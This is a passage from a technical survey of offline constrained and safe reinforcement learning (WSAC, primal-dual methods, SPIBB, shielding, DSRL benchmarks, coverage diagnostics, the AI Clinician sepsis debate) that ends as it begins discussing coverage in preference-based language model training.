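The data only have to cover the reference policy, and W must contain that policy's density ratio. The function classes must still contain the reward and cost functions of every policy, but they need not be Bellman-complete. The safety guarantee is relative to the reference policy's cost, so the theorem guarantees that the learned policy meets the original problem's limit only if the reference policy meets it with enough room for the error terms.

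The V_max/λ term can be large. Wei and colleagues scale average costs to lie between −1 and 1 and let λ range from 1 to 20 in their main experiments. At γ = 0.9, the term is 0.5 even for λ = 20, a quarter of the width of the cost range.

WSAC's main property is safe robust policy improvement, which means that, for a wide range of β, the learned policy does about as well as the logging policy or better in both reward and cost. In a small test problem, the logging policies were mixtures of an optimal policy and a random one. WSAC improved on them and stayed within the cost limit, even when the logging policy did not. An ablation in the same kind of problem used a cost limit of 0.1. Removing the weighted Bellman error raised the average cost from 0.014 to 0.323. Removing the one-sided penalty left both cost and reward unchanged at the reported precision, so this test gives no evidence that the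 new penalty matters.

### Adjusting the price of cost

WSAC keeps the penalty weight λ fixed in its theory. The more traditional primal-dual approach treats it as a price and adjusts it during learning. The objective is

J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − τ).

The algorithm improves the policy under the current penalty for harm, then raises the penalty if the policy exceeds the safety limit and lowers it otherwise. In the hospital example, B cures 5 percentage points more patients than A and kills 1.9 points more, so the two are equally good when the penalty for one death equals about 2.6 cures. If at most 1% of patients may die, the best policy gives B to about 47% of patients and A to the rest, which cures 72.4% overall.

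Coverage is a problem for primal-dual methods because they must estimate the current policy's expected harm each time they update the penalty on harm (the Lagrange multiplier). Early on, when the penalty is low, that policy may choose a rare treatment. If only five patients in the data received it, probably none of them died, so the penalty stays low when it should rise. *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Li and Tewari, 2023) therefore assumes that the data cover every policy in the class. An earlier method by Le and colleagues (2019) needed both this coverage and Bellman completeness.

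*A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (Chen, Zhang and Wen, 2022) proves a guarantee for a primal-dual method under single-policy coverage, at least for problems with finitely many states and actions. Wei and colleagues later conjectured that primal-dual methods need all-policy coverage, citing Cui and Du's result that covering a single equilibrium isn't enough in two-player games. The analogy with games is weaker than it looks, because the learner in Cui and Du's game needs separate data for each move the opponent can make. In a primal-dual method, the opponent only sets the weight on the cost, which doesn't affect the environment, so one record of a reward and a cost gives the payoff at every weight.

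Chen and colleagues avoid unreliable cost estimates by searching over occupancies, as PRO-RL does, and capping the density ratio. A candidate's cost is then a weighted average over the log with no extreme weights. With S states, |A| actions and I limits, the method needs

n = Õ( min{S|A|, S + I} · C* / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) )

records, where C* is the coefficient for an optimal policy, with an extra condition on the sum of its density ratios. A lower bound matches this formula except for one factor of 1/(1 − γ) and logarithms. Adding a limit therefore increases the bound by no more than adding a state would, because some optimal policy uses at most S + I state-action pairs. The hospital, with one state and one limit, needs a mixture of two treatments.

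Chen and colleagues can also guarantee, with high probability, that the learned policy doesn't break the limit at all. They tighten the limit by a margin κ during learning, which reduces the return by an amount of order κ/φ, where φ measures how far inside the limit some covered policy can stay. The existence of such a policy is called Slater's condition, and they prove that no offline algorithm can guarantee zero violation without it. They also assume that the learner knows a value of φ.

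Later papers extend single-policy guarantees to larger problems. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) gives a computationally efficient method for linear MDPs that needs on the order of 1/ε² samples when the data cover only the relevant features. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* presents PDOCRL, an algorithm for general function classes. Many earlier methods learn a density ratio and then extract a policy from it, a step that can fail on a finite sample even with two states and two actions. PDOCRL avoids this step by including the policy as a variable in the optimization.

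With general function classes, a suboptimal policy may again solve the equations, a problem that PRO-RL removed with regularization. In the constrained problem, this may happen even when the classes contain the optimal policy, its occupancy and the optimal value function for every Lagrange multiplier. PDOCRL rules it out by requiring a class that contains suitable value functions for every policy.

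| Source | Policies the data must cover | Main condition on function classes | Safety guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | All | Value functions of every policy; optimal policy's density ratio | Meets the limit approximately, or exactly with a stricter target |
| Chen and colleagues | An optimal one | None (finitely many states and actions) | Meets the limit |
| *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* | An optimal one | Value functions of every policy; optimal policy's density ratio | Meets the limit approximately |
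| Wei and colleagues | The reference policy | Value functions of every policy; reference policy's density ratio | Costs little more than the reference policy |

In all four cases, the guarantees on safety and return both assume coverage, so a user who can't verify the coverage can't rely on either. The rule that discards policies by their upper bounds is less demanding, because when coverage is poor it outputs no policy instead of one without a guarantee.

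### Doing no worse than before

Sometimes nobody can state a limit, but there is an existing policy that people trust. Safe policy improvement aims to satisfy

J(π̂) ≥ J(π_b) − ζ

with high probability, where π_b is the existing, or baseline, policy and ζ is a small allowance.

SPIBB, which Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes introduced in 2019, is a widely used method. The user picks a count threshold. If a state-action pair appears in the log no more often than the threshold, the learner must keep the baseline policy's probability for it. The learner moves all the remaining probability in that state to the well-sampled action with the highest estimated value.

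With a minimum count of 50 and the doctors' current practice as the baseline, the hospital keeps each rare treatment at its current 0.5% share. It gives the remaining 90% of patients whichever of A and B looks better in the log. If that is B, the cure rate rises from 68.5% to 72.5%. In about one log in seven, A looks better by chance and the cure rate falls to 68%, so the allowance ζ must be large enough to cover this drop.

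"Safe" here refers to the return. If the reward counts only cures, the switch to B raises deaths from A and B together from 0.28% to 1.8% of all patients. The learner also keeps using each rare treatment as often as the doctors did, even if that treatment is dangerous. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) stresses that SPIBB assumes a safe baseline and does not bound the actual safety of the result. It adds that a tight guarantee requires a prohibitive number of records, so users usually treat the minimum count as a tuning parameter. The paper's experiments set it to 3 or 7.

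ATAC (Cheng et al., 2022) uses the same zero-gain argument as WSAC, but only for return. It chooses the policy with the best worst-case gain over the logging policy. With unlimited data, the argument works for any weight on the Bellman error, so ATAC is less sensitive to tuning than a method that needs a carefully chosen lower bound. Wei and colleagues list its error as shrinking in proportion to n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as much data.

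ARMOR (Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to candidate models of the environment and can use any reference policy the user supplies. The reference policy has zero gain over itself in every model, so the learned policy is no worse than the reference in the true environment if the true model is among the candidates. This holds even if the data don't cover the reference. Without coverage, however, the learner may find no policy that improves on the reference in every candidate model, and may return the reference unchanged.

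The logging policy is always available as a baseline, with a coverage coefficient of 1. If the log comes from many doctors, the baseline is their combined practice. Improvement guarantees are therefore the easiest to obtain, but their value depends on how good the baseline is. If 3% of patients die under the logged practice, a policy under which slightly fewer die satisfies a guarantee of doing no worse.

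### Blocking risky actions

Galesloot and colleagues combine SPIBB with a shield, a filter that removes risky actions before the learner chooses among the rest. Earlier shields mostly relied on a known model of everything that matters for safety. Theirs uses the log, a list of unsafe and target states, and knowledge of which transitions are possible. It works in three steps:

1. For each possible transition, compute a confidence interval on its probability from the log.
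2. For each state-action pair, find the worst-case probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state, assuming the safest choices afterwards.
3. Block the action unless that probability is above 1 − θ.

The learner then removes blocked actions from the baseline, shares their probability equally among the allowed actions, and runs SPIBB with what is left.

If the log contains no record of an action, the probability of each possible next state could be anything from nearly 0 to 1. The shield then blocks the action if any of those states is unsafe and allows it if all of them are safe enough. The guarantee therefore holds without coverage, but the shield allows few actions unless the intervals are narrow. For a process with 50 states, 4 actions and 4 possible next states for each state-action pair, the method needs about 480 records of a pair to estimate its transition probabilities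 to within 0.1, at an overall confidence of 90%. If no action in a state meets the threshold, the practical version allows the least risky ones, and the guarantee no longer applies.

Even when the guarantee applies, it is weaker than a limit on the policy's total risk. The shield allows an action if safe behaviour is still likely afterwards, and it does not count risks that the policy has already taken. With θ = 0.2, it allows an action with an immediate 19% chance of disaster if the policy could avoid all risk afterwards. A policy that takes five such actions in a row has a 65% chance of disaster, although the shield allows each one.

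The experiments used four simulated environments, including a simplified Pacman maze with about 118,000 states, and repeated each test 1,000 times. With small datasets, the shielded methods generally had higher returns than the unshielded ones. In Pacman, the average of the ten worst shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs at every dataset size. Some advantage is to be expected, because the shield gave the learner knowledge about danger that the unshielded methods lacked.

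Galesloot and colleagues infer safety from the sign of the average return, because only unsafe states have negative rewards. They don't report how often the learned policies reached unsafe states. A negative average shows that a policy sometimes reaches an unsafe state, but a policy with a positive average may reach one too. In some environments, the shielded baseline performed worse as the dataset grew, because more actions passed the fixed threshold as the intervals narrowed.

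### Results on shared benchmarks

Several papers on cost limits use DSRL, a public collection of logs from simulated robots and vehicles. The logs combine runs by agents trained under different limits, so many logged runs exceed the limit in a given test. Researchers usually report a normalized cost, the average cost divided by the limit, so a value above 1 is a violation. The table shows Wei and colleagues' results for four tasks, averaged over three limits and three random seeds.

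| Method | Average reward | Average normalized cost | Tasks over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all runs | 0.44 | 2.85 | 3 of 4 |
| Imitation of safe runs only | 0.32 | 0.85 | 1 of 4 |
| CDT, a sequence model given a target reward and cost | 0.55 | 1.06 | 2 of 4 |
| BCQL, with an adjustable price on cost | 0.49 | 1.98 | 3 of 4 |
| BEARL, with an adjustable price on cost | 0.55 | 2.16 | 3 of 4 |
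| CPQ, which penalizes unfamiliar actions | 0.51 | 1.61 | 2 of 4 |
| COptiDICE, which learns density ratios | 0.34 | 2.11 | 4 of 4 |
| WSAC | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0 of 4 |

WSAC is the only method in the table that kept its average cost within the limit on every task. Its theorem guarantees that it is about as safe as the logging policy, which doesn't explain this result. On BallCircle, where a ball has to circle inside a safety zone, imitating the log led to an average cost of 4.71 times the limit, so the guarantee would have allowed a far higher cost than WSAC's 0.51 times the limit.

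The reward results fit the theorem less well. On PointPush, where a robot pushes a box past hazards, WSAC scored 0.07 and plain imitation scored 0.18, and both stayed within the limit. On PointButton, where a robot has to touch the right button, WSAC scored 0.11 and imitation scored 0.27, but imitation broke the limit. If imitation reproduces the logging policy, WSAC earned less reward than that policy on both tasks.

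The version that Wei and colleagues tested also differs from the one they analysed. It replaces the weighted Bellman error with a squared error, which has the next-state variance problem described in the second section. It adds a separately tuned amount to the cost estimates and uses different weights for the two critics.

PDOCRL's average cost stayed within the limit on all eight DSRL tasks tested in its paper, with an average normalized cost of 0.30. On BallCircle and the similar CarCircle, its cost was lower than WSAC's (0.21 and 0.11, compared with 0.51 and 0.55), but so was its reward (0.61 and 0.63, compared with 0.74 and 0.65). Its reward was 0.10 or lower on four of the eight tasks, including −0.26 on one. Imitating only the safe runs had an average reward of 0.52 and an average cost of 0.82 on the same tasks. PDOCRL was therefore safer on average than this simple filtering, but its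 low rewards made it much less useful.

Both papers report average costs but not the share of runs that exceeded the limit. That share could be substantial even when the average cost is low. On one task, PDOCRL's normalized cost averaged 0.84 with a standard deviation of 1.01, so some of the results behind that average must have exceeded the limit.

### Limits that must hold in every state

A policy can meet an average limit while exposing some patients to more risk than the limit. In the hospital's best policy under a 1% limit, 47% of patients receive B and face a 2% risk of death. An average limit can also allow treatments nobody has tried. With the upper limits from the event-free log, the hospital could give an untried drug to 0.24% of its patients and A to the rest, and the policy would pass even if the drug killed everyone who took it. The benchmarks also limit average cost. A limit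 of 40 on BallCircle allows an average cost of 40 per run, and each unit of cost means the ball was outside its safety zone.

A stricter requirement is that the policy never enters an unsafe state. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, study this version of the problem. The relevant quantity is the worst moment of a run instead of the sum of its costs:

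V_h(s) = min over π of max over t of h(s_t), starting from s,

where h is positive in unsafe states and zero or negative elsewhere. A state is feasible if V_h(s) ≤ 0, which means that some policy can stay safe for ever from that state. A car travelling fast towards a nearby wall is in a safe but infeasible state, because it hasn't crashed yet but can no longer stop.

When supervisors step in before each collision, the log ends in near-collision states with no recorded cost. A learner that treats these interventions as safe endings assigns those states a future cost of zero. Its cost bound is then wrong even in states the log covers, and more data collected the same way won't correct it. Even without interventions, a finite number of runs without a violation can't show that the probability of a violation is exactly zero. Guaranteeing zero violations therefore requires knowledge from outside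 the data, such as which transitions are physically impossible.

Xue and colleagues get some of this knowledge from a written description of the safety rule. In their method, PROCO, a language model turns the description into a cost function that also marks states close to danger as unsafe. If a few unsafe records (at most 100) are available, PROCO checks that the function flags all of them. It also checks that the function flags an acceptable share of the safe records. A set of models learned from the log then simulates what happens when the policy deviates from the logged behaviour, and PROCO uses the simulated violations to identify infeasible states.

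Xue and colleagues report that adding PROCO to existing methods improved safety by more than 400% on logs with no violations. Their strongest theorem assumes that the true dynamics always lie within the set of learned models, which they say rarely holds in practice. The models are also least reliable for actions missing from the log, such as dangerous ones that careful operators avoid. Also marking states near the danger as unsafe reduces the problem, because the simulation then reaches a marked state in fewer steps and accumulates less error.

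## How can one tell from a log which policies it covers?

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the log covers a particular policy. For the hospital's single decision, we can check this by counting patients. For a sequence of decisions, counting isn't enough, because C_π compares the log with the states and actions that π would visit. The states π would visit depend on the transition probabilities, which the learner has to estimate from the same log whose coverage is in doubt.

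Suppose a policy starts every patient on a drug that 20 of 1,000 logged patients received, and the drug causes an otherwise unknown complication in 5% of patients. There is a 36% chance that none of the 20 had the complication, in which case the log doesn't show that the policy leads to it. The policy's coefficient can be as low as 50 if doctors would treat the complication as the policy does, but it is infinite if they never would, and a log without the complication can't be used to tell which is true.

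The optimal policy's coefficient is even harder to determine, because nobody knows in advance which policy is optimal. If a rare treatment were the hospital's best, the coefficient would be 200 instead of 10.

We can bound a policy's coverage coefficient C_π without knowing the transition probabilities if the logging probabilities were recorded and the policy stays close to them. But doctors, for example, don't record the probabilities with which they choose treatments. For most logs, the only policy certain to be covered is the logging policy itself, whose coefficient is 1. Several partial checks exist for other policies, but they are better at revealing poor coverage than at confirming good coverage.

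### Counting actions in each state

The simplest check is to count how often the log contains the policy's action in each logged state. If that action never appears in 300 visits to a state, we can be 95% confident that the logging policy takes it there less than 1% of the time. If so, a policy that takes this action and visits the state as often as the log does has a coefficient above 100.

High counts don't establish coverage, because they don't show how often the policy visits each state. In the 20-step example from the third section, where one of the two actions at each step ends the run, a random log takes each action half the time in every state, but its coefficient for the policy that always continues is over a million.

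The counts also depend on how we define a state. Merging different patients into one state can make an action look better supported than it is, as with treatment B and the severely ill patients in the first section.

The choice of states can be fairly arbitrary. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues studied records of sepsis, a severe infection that damages the organs. They grouped patients' measurements into 100 clusters, treated each cluster as a state and learned a policy that chose among 25 treatments. When they repeated the clustering from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%.

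### Effective sample size

If a few records carry nearly all the weight w in importance sampling, the estimate rests on those few, however long the log is. The effective sample size measures this:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw².

The formula comes from the variance of a weighted average. If each outcome has variance σ² and we treat the weights as fixed, the weighted average has variance σ²Σw²/(Σw)², the same as a plain average of n_eff records. For the policy "always B", 100 patients have weight 10 and the rest have weight zero, so n_eff is 1,000²/(100 × 10²) = 100.

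| Policy | Average weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 800 |
| Always B | 1 | 100 |
| Always one particular rare treatment | 1 | 5 |
| Each of the 22 treatments with equal probability | 1 | 121 |
| A or an untried drug, with equal probability | 0.5 | 800 |

In the first four rows, dividing 1,000 by the effective sample size gives the averaged coverage coefficient from the first section. But the effective sample size can mislead. In the last row it is as high as for always A, even though half of the policy's patients would receive a drug that nobody in the log received. The average weight reveals the problem, because it should be close to 1. Weighted importance sampling, a popular variant, hides this warning sign by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. It would estimate the policy's success rate at 0.70, which is A's rate, regardless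 of the untried drug's effect.

When each record contains several decisions, the effective sample size can be tiny even for a large log. Suppose a log has 10,000 ten-step records, and the logging policy chose between two actions by coin flip at each step. A fixed deterministic policy matches a complete record with probability 1 in 1,024, so about 10 records match and the rest get zero weight.

A randomized policy that takes the preferred action 75% of the time has a much larger effective sample size, about 1,070, because each step multiplies a record's weight by 1.5 or 0.5. Gottesman and colleagues suggest evaluating randomized policies for this reason. They add that a system that offers several options, each with a probability, lets doctors use their own judgement.

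A small effective sample means importance sampling can't evaluate the policy, but C_π may still be small, as in the coin-flip example from the first section. A method that uses states could then evaluate the policy accurately if the recorded states capture everything that matters.

### Estimating ratios and uncertainty

Instead of weighting whole records, we can try to estimate the density ratio w(s, a) = d^π(s, a)/d^D(s, a) directly. The balance condition from the fifth section implies that for every function f,

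E_{d^D}[ w(s, a)(f(s, a) − γ f(s′, π)) ] = (1 − γ) E_{μ₀}[ f(s, π) ].

For any function f and ratio w, we can estimate both sides of the equation from the log and a sample of starting states. A learner can therefore search a class of ratios for one that satisfies the equation for many functions f. If none comes close, either the class is too small or the log lacks data on part of what the policy does.

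For example, suppose the records show patients being moved to intensive care but nothing that happened to them there. Let f be 1 for a patient in intensive care and 0 otherwise. If nobody starts in intensive care, the right-hand side is zero, but the left-hand side is negative for any ratio that gives weight to these transfers, so the check detects the gap. It doesn't detect the complication that none of the 20 patients had, because a function that is nonzero only for that complication gives zero on both sides. The largest ratio also tends to be at the rarest state-action pairs, where the estimate is based on the least data.

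Uncertainty penalties are another possible measure of coverage. With linear features, the penalty in PEVI is proportional to the square root of the leverage score, φᵀΛ⁻¹φ. If each treatment has its own feature, the score is one divided by the number of patients on that treatment, so it is 1/800 for A and 1/5 for a rare treatment. In the dose example, where the outcome follows a straight line, the untried dose 1 has a score of 1/1,000 in a log of 1,000 patients, the same as if every patient had received it. A small penalty can therefore come from a strong assumption, such as the straight line, as well as from plenty of data.

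Steier suggests a test of whether the features are adequate for a linear value function. The test fits the function to data from a random policy and checks whether the Bellman errors on held-out data grow with the horizon. If they do, the features are inadequate. However, hospitals rarely have data from a random policy, and no test based on these errors can detect a bad fit at doses that no patient received. Neural networks have no formula for uncertainty as simple as the one for linear models. A common substitute is to train several networks and measure how much their predictions differ, but networks with similar designs can make the same wrong prediction where there is no data.

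Despite its limits, such a measure can be used to decide whether to deploy a policy. Steier recommends estimating density ratios or leverage scores before trying to improve a policy. If coverage looks poor, the user should report intervals for the policy's value and wait for more data before deploying it.

### Why the learned policy needs its own check

In supervised learning, we can test any model on held-out data. Jiang and Xie point out that the error rate of any fixed classifier on n held-out examples is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of its true error rate, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, that is about four percentage points. Offline reinforcement learning has no comparable test, because the held-out records also come from the logging policy.

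Suppose the hospital's learner picks a rare treatment that cured four of its five patients, and the hospital then evaluates it on a second log of 1,000 patients. The second log removes the selection bias, so the estimate is right on average. But it contains only five more patients on that treatment, and there is a 19% chance that at least four of them recover. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 patients on the treatment are enough to estimate its success rate to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, and a log would need about 148,000 patients to include that many.

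Estimating a policy's return accurately requires data that cover that policy, but finding a valid lower bound on the return does not. A pessimistic learner can therefore compete with a covered comparator even if the data barely cover the policy it learns.

Checking the comparator's coverage therefore doesn't show how accurately we can predict the learned policy's results. To know how much better the learned policy is than the comparator, or how often it causes a harm that the reward omits, the hospital has to check the coverage of the policy it intends to use. The lower bound may also depend on Bellman completeness, which Steier notes can rarely be checked in practice.

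### Choosing among estimators

The many methods for off-policy evaluation include importance sampling, fitted-Q evaluation, density ratios and hybrids of these, and each has settings to choose. When their estimates disagree, one can't choose between them by comparing their errors on held-out data, because the error that matters is the distance from the policy's true return, which the log doesn't contain.

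Bellman error on held-out data is a tempting substitute, but it can favour the wrong answer. Suppose half of the patients receive treatment X, which leads to a good or a poor response with equal probability, and half receive Y, which always leads to a good response. Every patient with a good response recovers, and nobody with a poor response does. Compare the true value function with a flatter one:

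| | True value | Flatter candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment X | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Treatment Y | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Good response | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Poor response | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Squared held-out error per patient | 0.125 | 0.094 |

The error is the sum of the squared differences between each prediction and the next one, or the final outcome. The flatter candidate has the smaller error even with unlimited data, although it underestimates treatment Y by a quarter. This is the variance problem from the second section. The remedy there, fitting a second function, works only if that function's class is rich enough, so we would have to choose that class too. Even a true Bellman error close to zero on the data is weak evidence about a policy the data don't cover.

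Choosing among value estimators is unsolved in general. Jiang and Xie note that realizability does not guarantee learning, and that this also affects evaluation and testing. Importance sampling avoids assumptions about value functions, so it can be a fairly neutral way to compare estimators when there are few decisions or the policy is close to the logging policy. In a simulator, researchers can run the policy and see which estimator came closest to its actual value, but the ranking may not carry over to real patients.

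### The AI Clinician and its critics

The best-known test case is sepsis treatment. Doctors decide how much intravenous fluid to give and when to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Practice varies widely, so the records contain many different decisions.

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained a policy called the AI Clinician on about 17,000 intensive-care admissions at one Boston hospital. They divided each stay into four-hour periods, grouped patients' conditions into 750 states and combined five fluid doses with five vasopressor doses to get 25 actions. The reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death. They built 500 candidate models and kept the one whose policy had the highest 95% lower bound on its estimated value. They tested it on about 79,000 admissions at other hospitals,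 where the median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. They concluded that the AI Clinician's treatments were on average reliably better than the doctors', and reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its advice.

Testing on other hospitals guards against having picked a lucky model out of 500, but it doesn't measure coverage. Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's creators, had examined coverage a few months earlier with a similar policy of their own. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 patients in their test set had a non-zero weight under the learned policy, and these patients stayed for 3.7 periods, compared with 13 for patients in general. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched the treatment of only 167 patients.

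These figures count patients with non-zero weights, so they are upper limits on the effective sample size from the formula. The count would be useless for the AI Clinician's own evaluation, because Komorowski and colleagues let the evaluated policy depart from its advice 1% of the time so that no record would have zero weight. Every patient would count, even though the few whose treatment matched the advice could still dominate the estimate. If the 1% is split evenly among the other 24 actions, a single disagreement cuts a record's weight by a factor of roughly 2,400, other things being equal.

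Gottesman and colleagues also found that the choice of estimator affected the conclusion. On a scale from −100 to 100, the unweighted estimators were wrong by many orders of magnitude. With a weighted doubly robust estimator, which combines importance sampling with a model, the learned policy appeared better than the doctors. Weighted importance sampling without a model did not show this advantage, and it ranked never treating anyone above all other policies. Only patients who received neither drug match that policy, and those patients were less ill to begin with.

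Plotting mortality against the difference between actual and recommended doses isn't a reliable way to judge a policy either. Gottesman and colleagues made this plot for a policy that chose doses at random and one that never treated anyone, and mortality was again lowest where the doses matched. For vasopressors, the plots for these two policies and the learned policy were indistinguishable. Very ill patients receive large doses and often die, so any policy that mostly recommends small doses will appear to have good results when doctors' doses match its recommendations.

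Jeter and colleagues (2019) criticized the AI Clinician. Among other things, they found that in their own version of the evaluation, a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the no-drug estimate uses only the healthiest patients. They argued that the same bias can't explain the AI Clinician's score, because its policy recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs.

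The reply rules out the simplest version of the objection, that the AI Clinician scored well by recommending no treatment. But patients whose treatment matches a policy can be unusual in other ways. In Gottesman and colleagues' test, the 25 matching patients had much shorter stays than the rest, even though that policy did recommend drugs.

Komorowski and colleagues also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. This is good evidence that the advice was not unheard of, but in the other 237 states, at most 5% of decisions agreed with it. A 5% agreement rate is also far too low for evaluating the policy by importance sampling. If agreement were independent between periods, doctors would have to agree with the policy about 70% of the time in each period for even 1% of 13-period records to match it throughout.

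The other check simulated 2.5 million patients with the learned transition probabilities. Predicted mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the records. But the simulated patients received the doctors' treatments, so the match shows only that the model reproduces mortality under the logging policy, whose coefficient is 1. The model could still be badly wrong about treatments that doctors rarely chose.

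Both sides agreed that the system wasn't ready for patients. Komorowski and colleagues called it a proof of concept that required prospective testing. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), whose authors included some of the people who built the AI Clinician, repeated that the effective sample had been only a few dozen patients. It concluded that learning from records is most reliable for refining what doctors already do.

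### Decisions based on information outside the log

Every check so far relies on the recorded state including everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose half of the hospital's patients are frail, and doctors can see this but don't record it, and give B only to robust patients. If B cures 75% of robust patients but only 35% of frail ones, the always-B policy would cure 55% of all patients, although B's success rate in the log is 75%.

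B would pass all the usual checks. It has a 10% share of the log, an effective sample of 100 and an average weight of 1, and a second log from the same hospital would confirm the 75%. A longer log would only make the learner more confident in this wrong answer. But no frail patient received B, so the true coefficient is infinite once we include frailty in the state.

Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can verify that the records include all such confounders. Someone who knows how doctors make these decisions has to judge whether anything important is missing. Even a recorded confounder can be lost when the learner compresses a patient's history into a state.

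In sepsis care, for example, doctors sometimes stop vasopressors because they consider further treatment futile, and the patient then dies. If the records omit the doctors' reason, a learner may misestimate the effect of stopping the drug. Komorowski and colleagues had to guess which cases these were. They tried to exclude them by removing patients whose vasopressors had stopped by the end of the recorded period and who died within 24 hours of that endpoint. The opposite problem also arose, because the records gave the AI Clinician some laboratory results before the doctors would have seen them.

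Some methods try to correct for information missing from the log. *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents an estimator for logs that omit part of the state and tests it on a simulated sepsis problem with 2,880 states but only 1,440 distinguishable observations, using 10,000 logged trajectories per test. Such methods replace the assumption that nothing is missing with assumptions about how the observations relate to the hidden part of the state. In a simulator, researchers can check the correction by comparing the estimate with the policy's true value, but a hospital can't make that comparison.

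The records may also be false. Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025) found that corrupting 1% of a dataset could cut performance by 90% (*Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*).

### Clinical work in 2025 and 2026

Learned treatment policies for sepsis have mostly been studied retrospectively. *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a review of critical-care medicine, finds that most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis therapy, calls for prospective evaluation and attention to causal factors before anyone deploys a learned policy.

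In OVISS (2025), Kalimouttou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to study when to start the vasopressor vasopressin in septic shock. Focusing on one drug should help with coverage, because there are then fewer points at which a patient's recorded treatment can differ from the policy. But Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, count it among the studies that judged recommendations retrospectively, without doctors using them.

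Sivaraman and colleagues tested a simpler system. For each four-hour period, it finds the 100 most similar periods in past records and recommends the treatment that had the lowest death rate in those periods. If all twelve treatment options appear among the 100 periods, each death rate is estimated from about eight cases on average. This is close to choosing the treatment with the best estimated outcome in the hospital's log.

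Weighted importance sampling on 6,928 new patients estimated the system's value to be 2.97 higher than the doctors' (95% interval 1.22 to 4.61). But its value was 1.43 lower than the doctors' among patients for whom the plausible treatments differed widely (from 4.21 lower to 1.83 higher), and 2.98 lower among patients with abnormal results in many organ systems (from 6.24 lower to 1.38 higher). Neither shortfall is statistically significant, but the system did significantly worse in each group than among the remaining patients. An average over all patients can therefore look good even when the policy does badly in the cases where doctors most want help.

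When doctors treat apparently similar patients very differently, the log covers more actions. Sivaraman and colleagues think that the best treatment is harder to predict in such cases, but the doctors may also be responding to something that the records leave out.

The overall estimate also has a coverage problem. The system agreed with the doctors on fluids in 67.6% of periods and on vasopressors in 90.5%, so it agreed on both in at most 67.6%. Patients in the training data had 30 periods on average. If agreement were independent from one period to the next, fewer than one in 100,000 records of that length would match the system's choices in every period. Agreement is probably much higher for some patients than for others. If so, the estimate depends heavily on patients with short or straightforward stays.

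The researchers then asked 228 critical-care physicians to treat six difficult cases on paper, and a panel of five experts rated every option. Unaided physicians chose a top-rated treatment 47.1% of the time. Always following the system's single recommendation would have produced a top-rated choice only 31.8% of the time, but physicians who saw that recommendation made one 56.3% of the time. Their improvement over unaided physicians was not statistically significant. When the advice was poor, physicians often chose a treatment close to the recommended one instead of accepting it outright. The policy that would determine patients' treatment is therefore how physicians respond to the advice, and records from before the system existed contain no examples of those responses.

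## What does coverage mean for training language models on human preferences?

A language model is a policy. The prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the model gives every possible response a probability. Developers who train a model on human preferences usually start from a reference model, π_ref, which has already learned from example answers. The reference model is the logging policy, because it generates two responses to each prompt. A human rater picks the better one, and a new model learns from these choices.

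Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) treat a whole response as a single action in *The Importance of Online Data*. They consider this reasonable because the state during writing is just the text so far, which leaves no transition probabilities to learn. Each prompt is then a one-decision problem like the hospital's, and Bellman completeness requires only realizability.

However, the number of possible responses is enormous. If the reference model gives each of the 100 words in a response a probability of 0.8, it produces that exact response about twice in ten billion attempts. A policy that always gives this response has a coverage coefficient of about 5 billion. Policies that spread their probability over many responses can have much smaller coefficients. For example, a policy that samples from the best tenth of the reference model's responses has a coefficient of 10.

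Language models are easier to study than hospitals in one respect, because a developer can compute the reference model's probability for any response. That probability is the logging probability only if the reference model wrote the responses that the raters compared.

### How comparisons become a reward

Theorists usually describe the raters' choices with the Bradley–Terry model. A rater prefers response a to response b with probability

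1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))),

where r is an unknown reward. A reward difference of 1 produces a 73% preference, and a difference of 5 produces 99.3%. Developers fit a reward model r̂ by choosing the function that makes the recorded choices most likely. Adding the same number to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of the probabilities, so comparisons reveal only differences between responses to the same prompt.

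This changes what the data must cover. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the reward is a linear function θᵀφ of known features. Their analysis replaces the feature matrix from the first section with one built from differences between the compared responses:

Σ_D = average of (φ(a) − φ(b))(φ(a) − φ(b))ᵀ.

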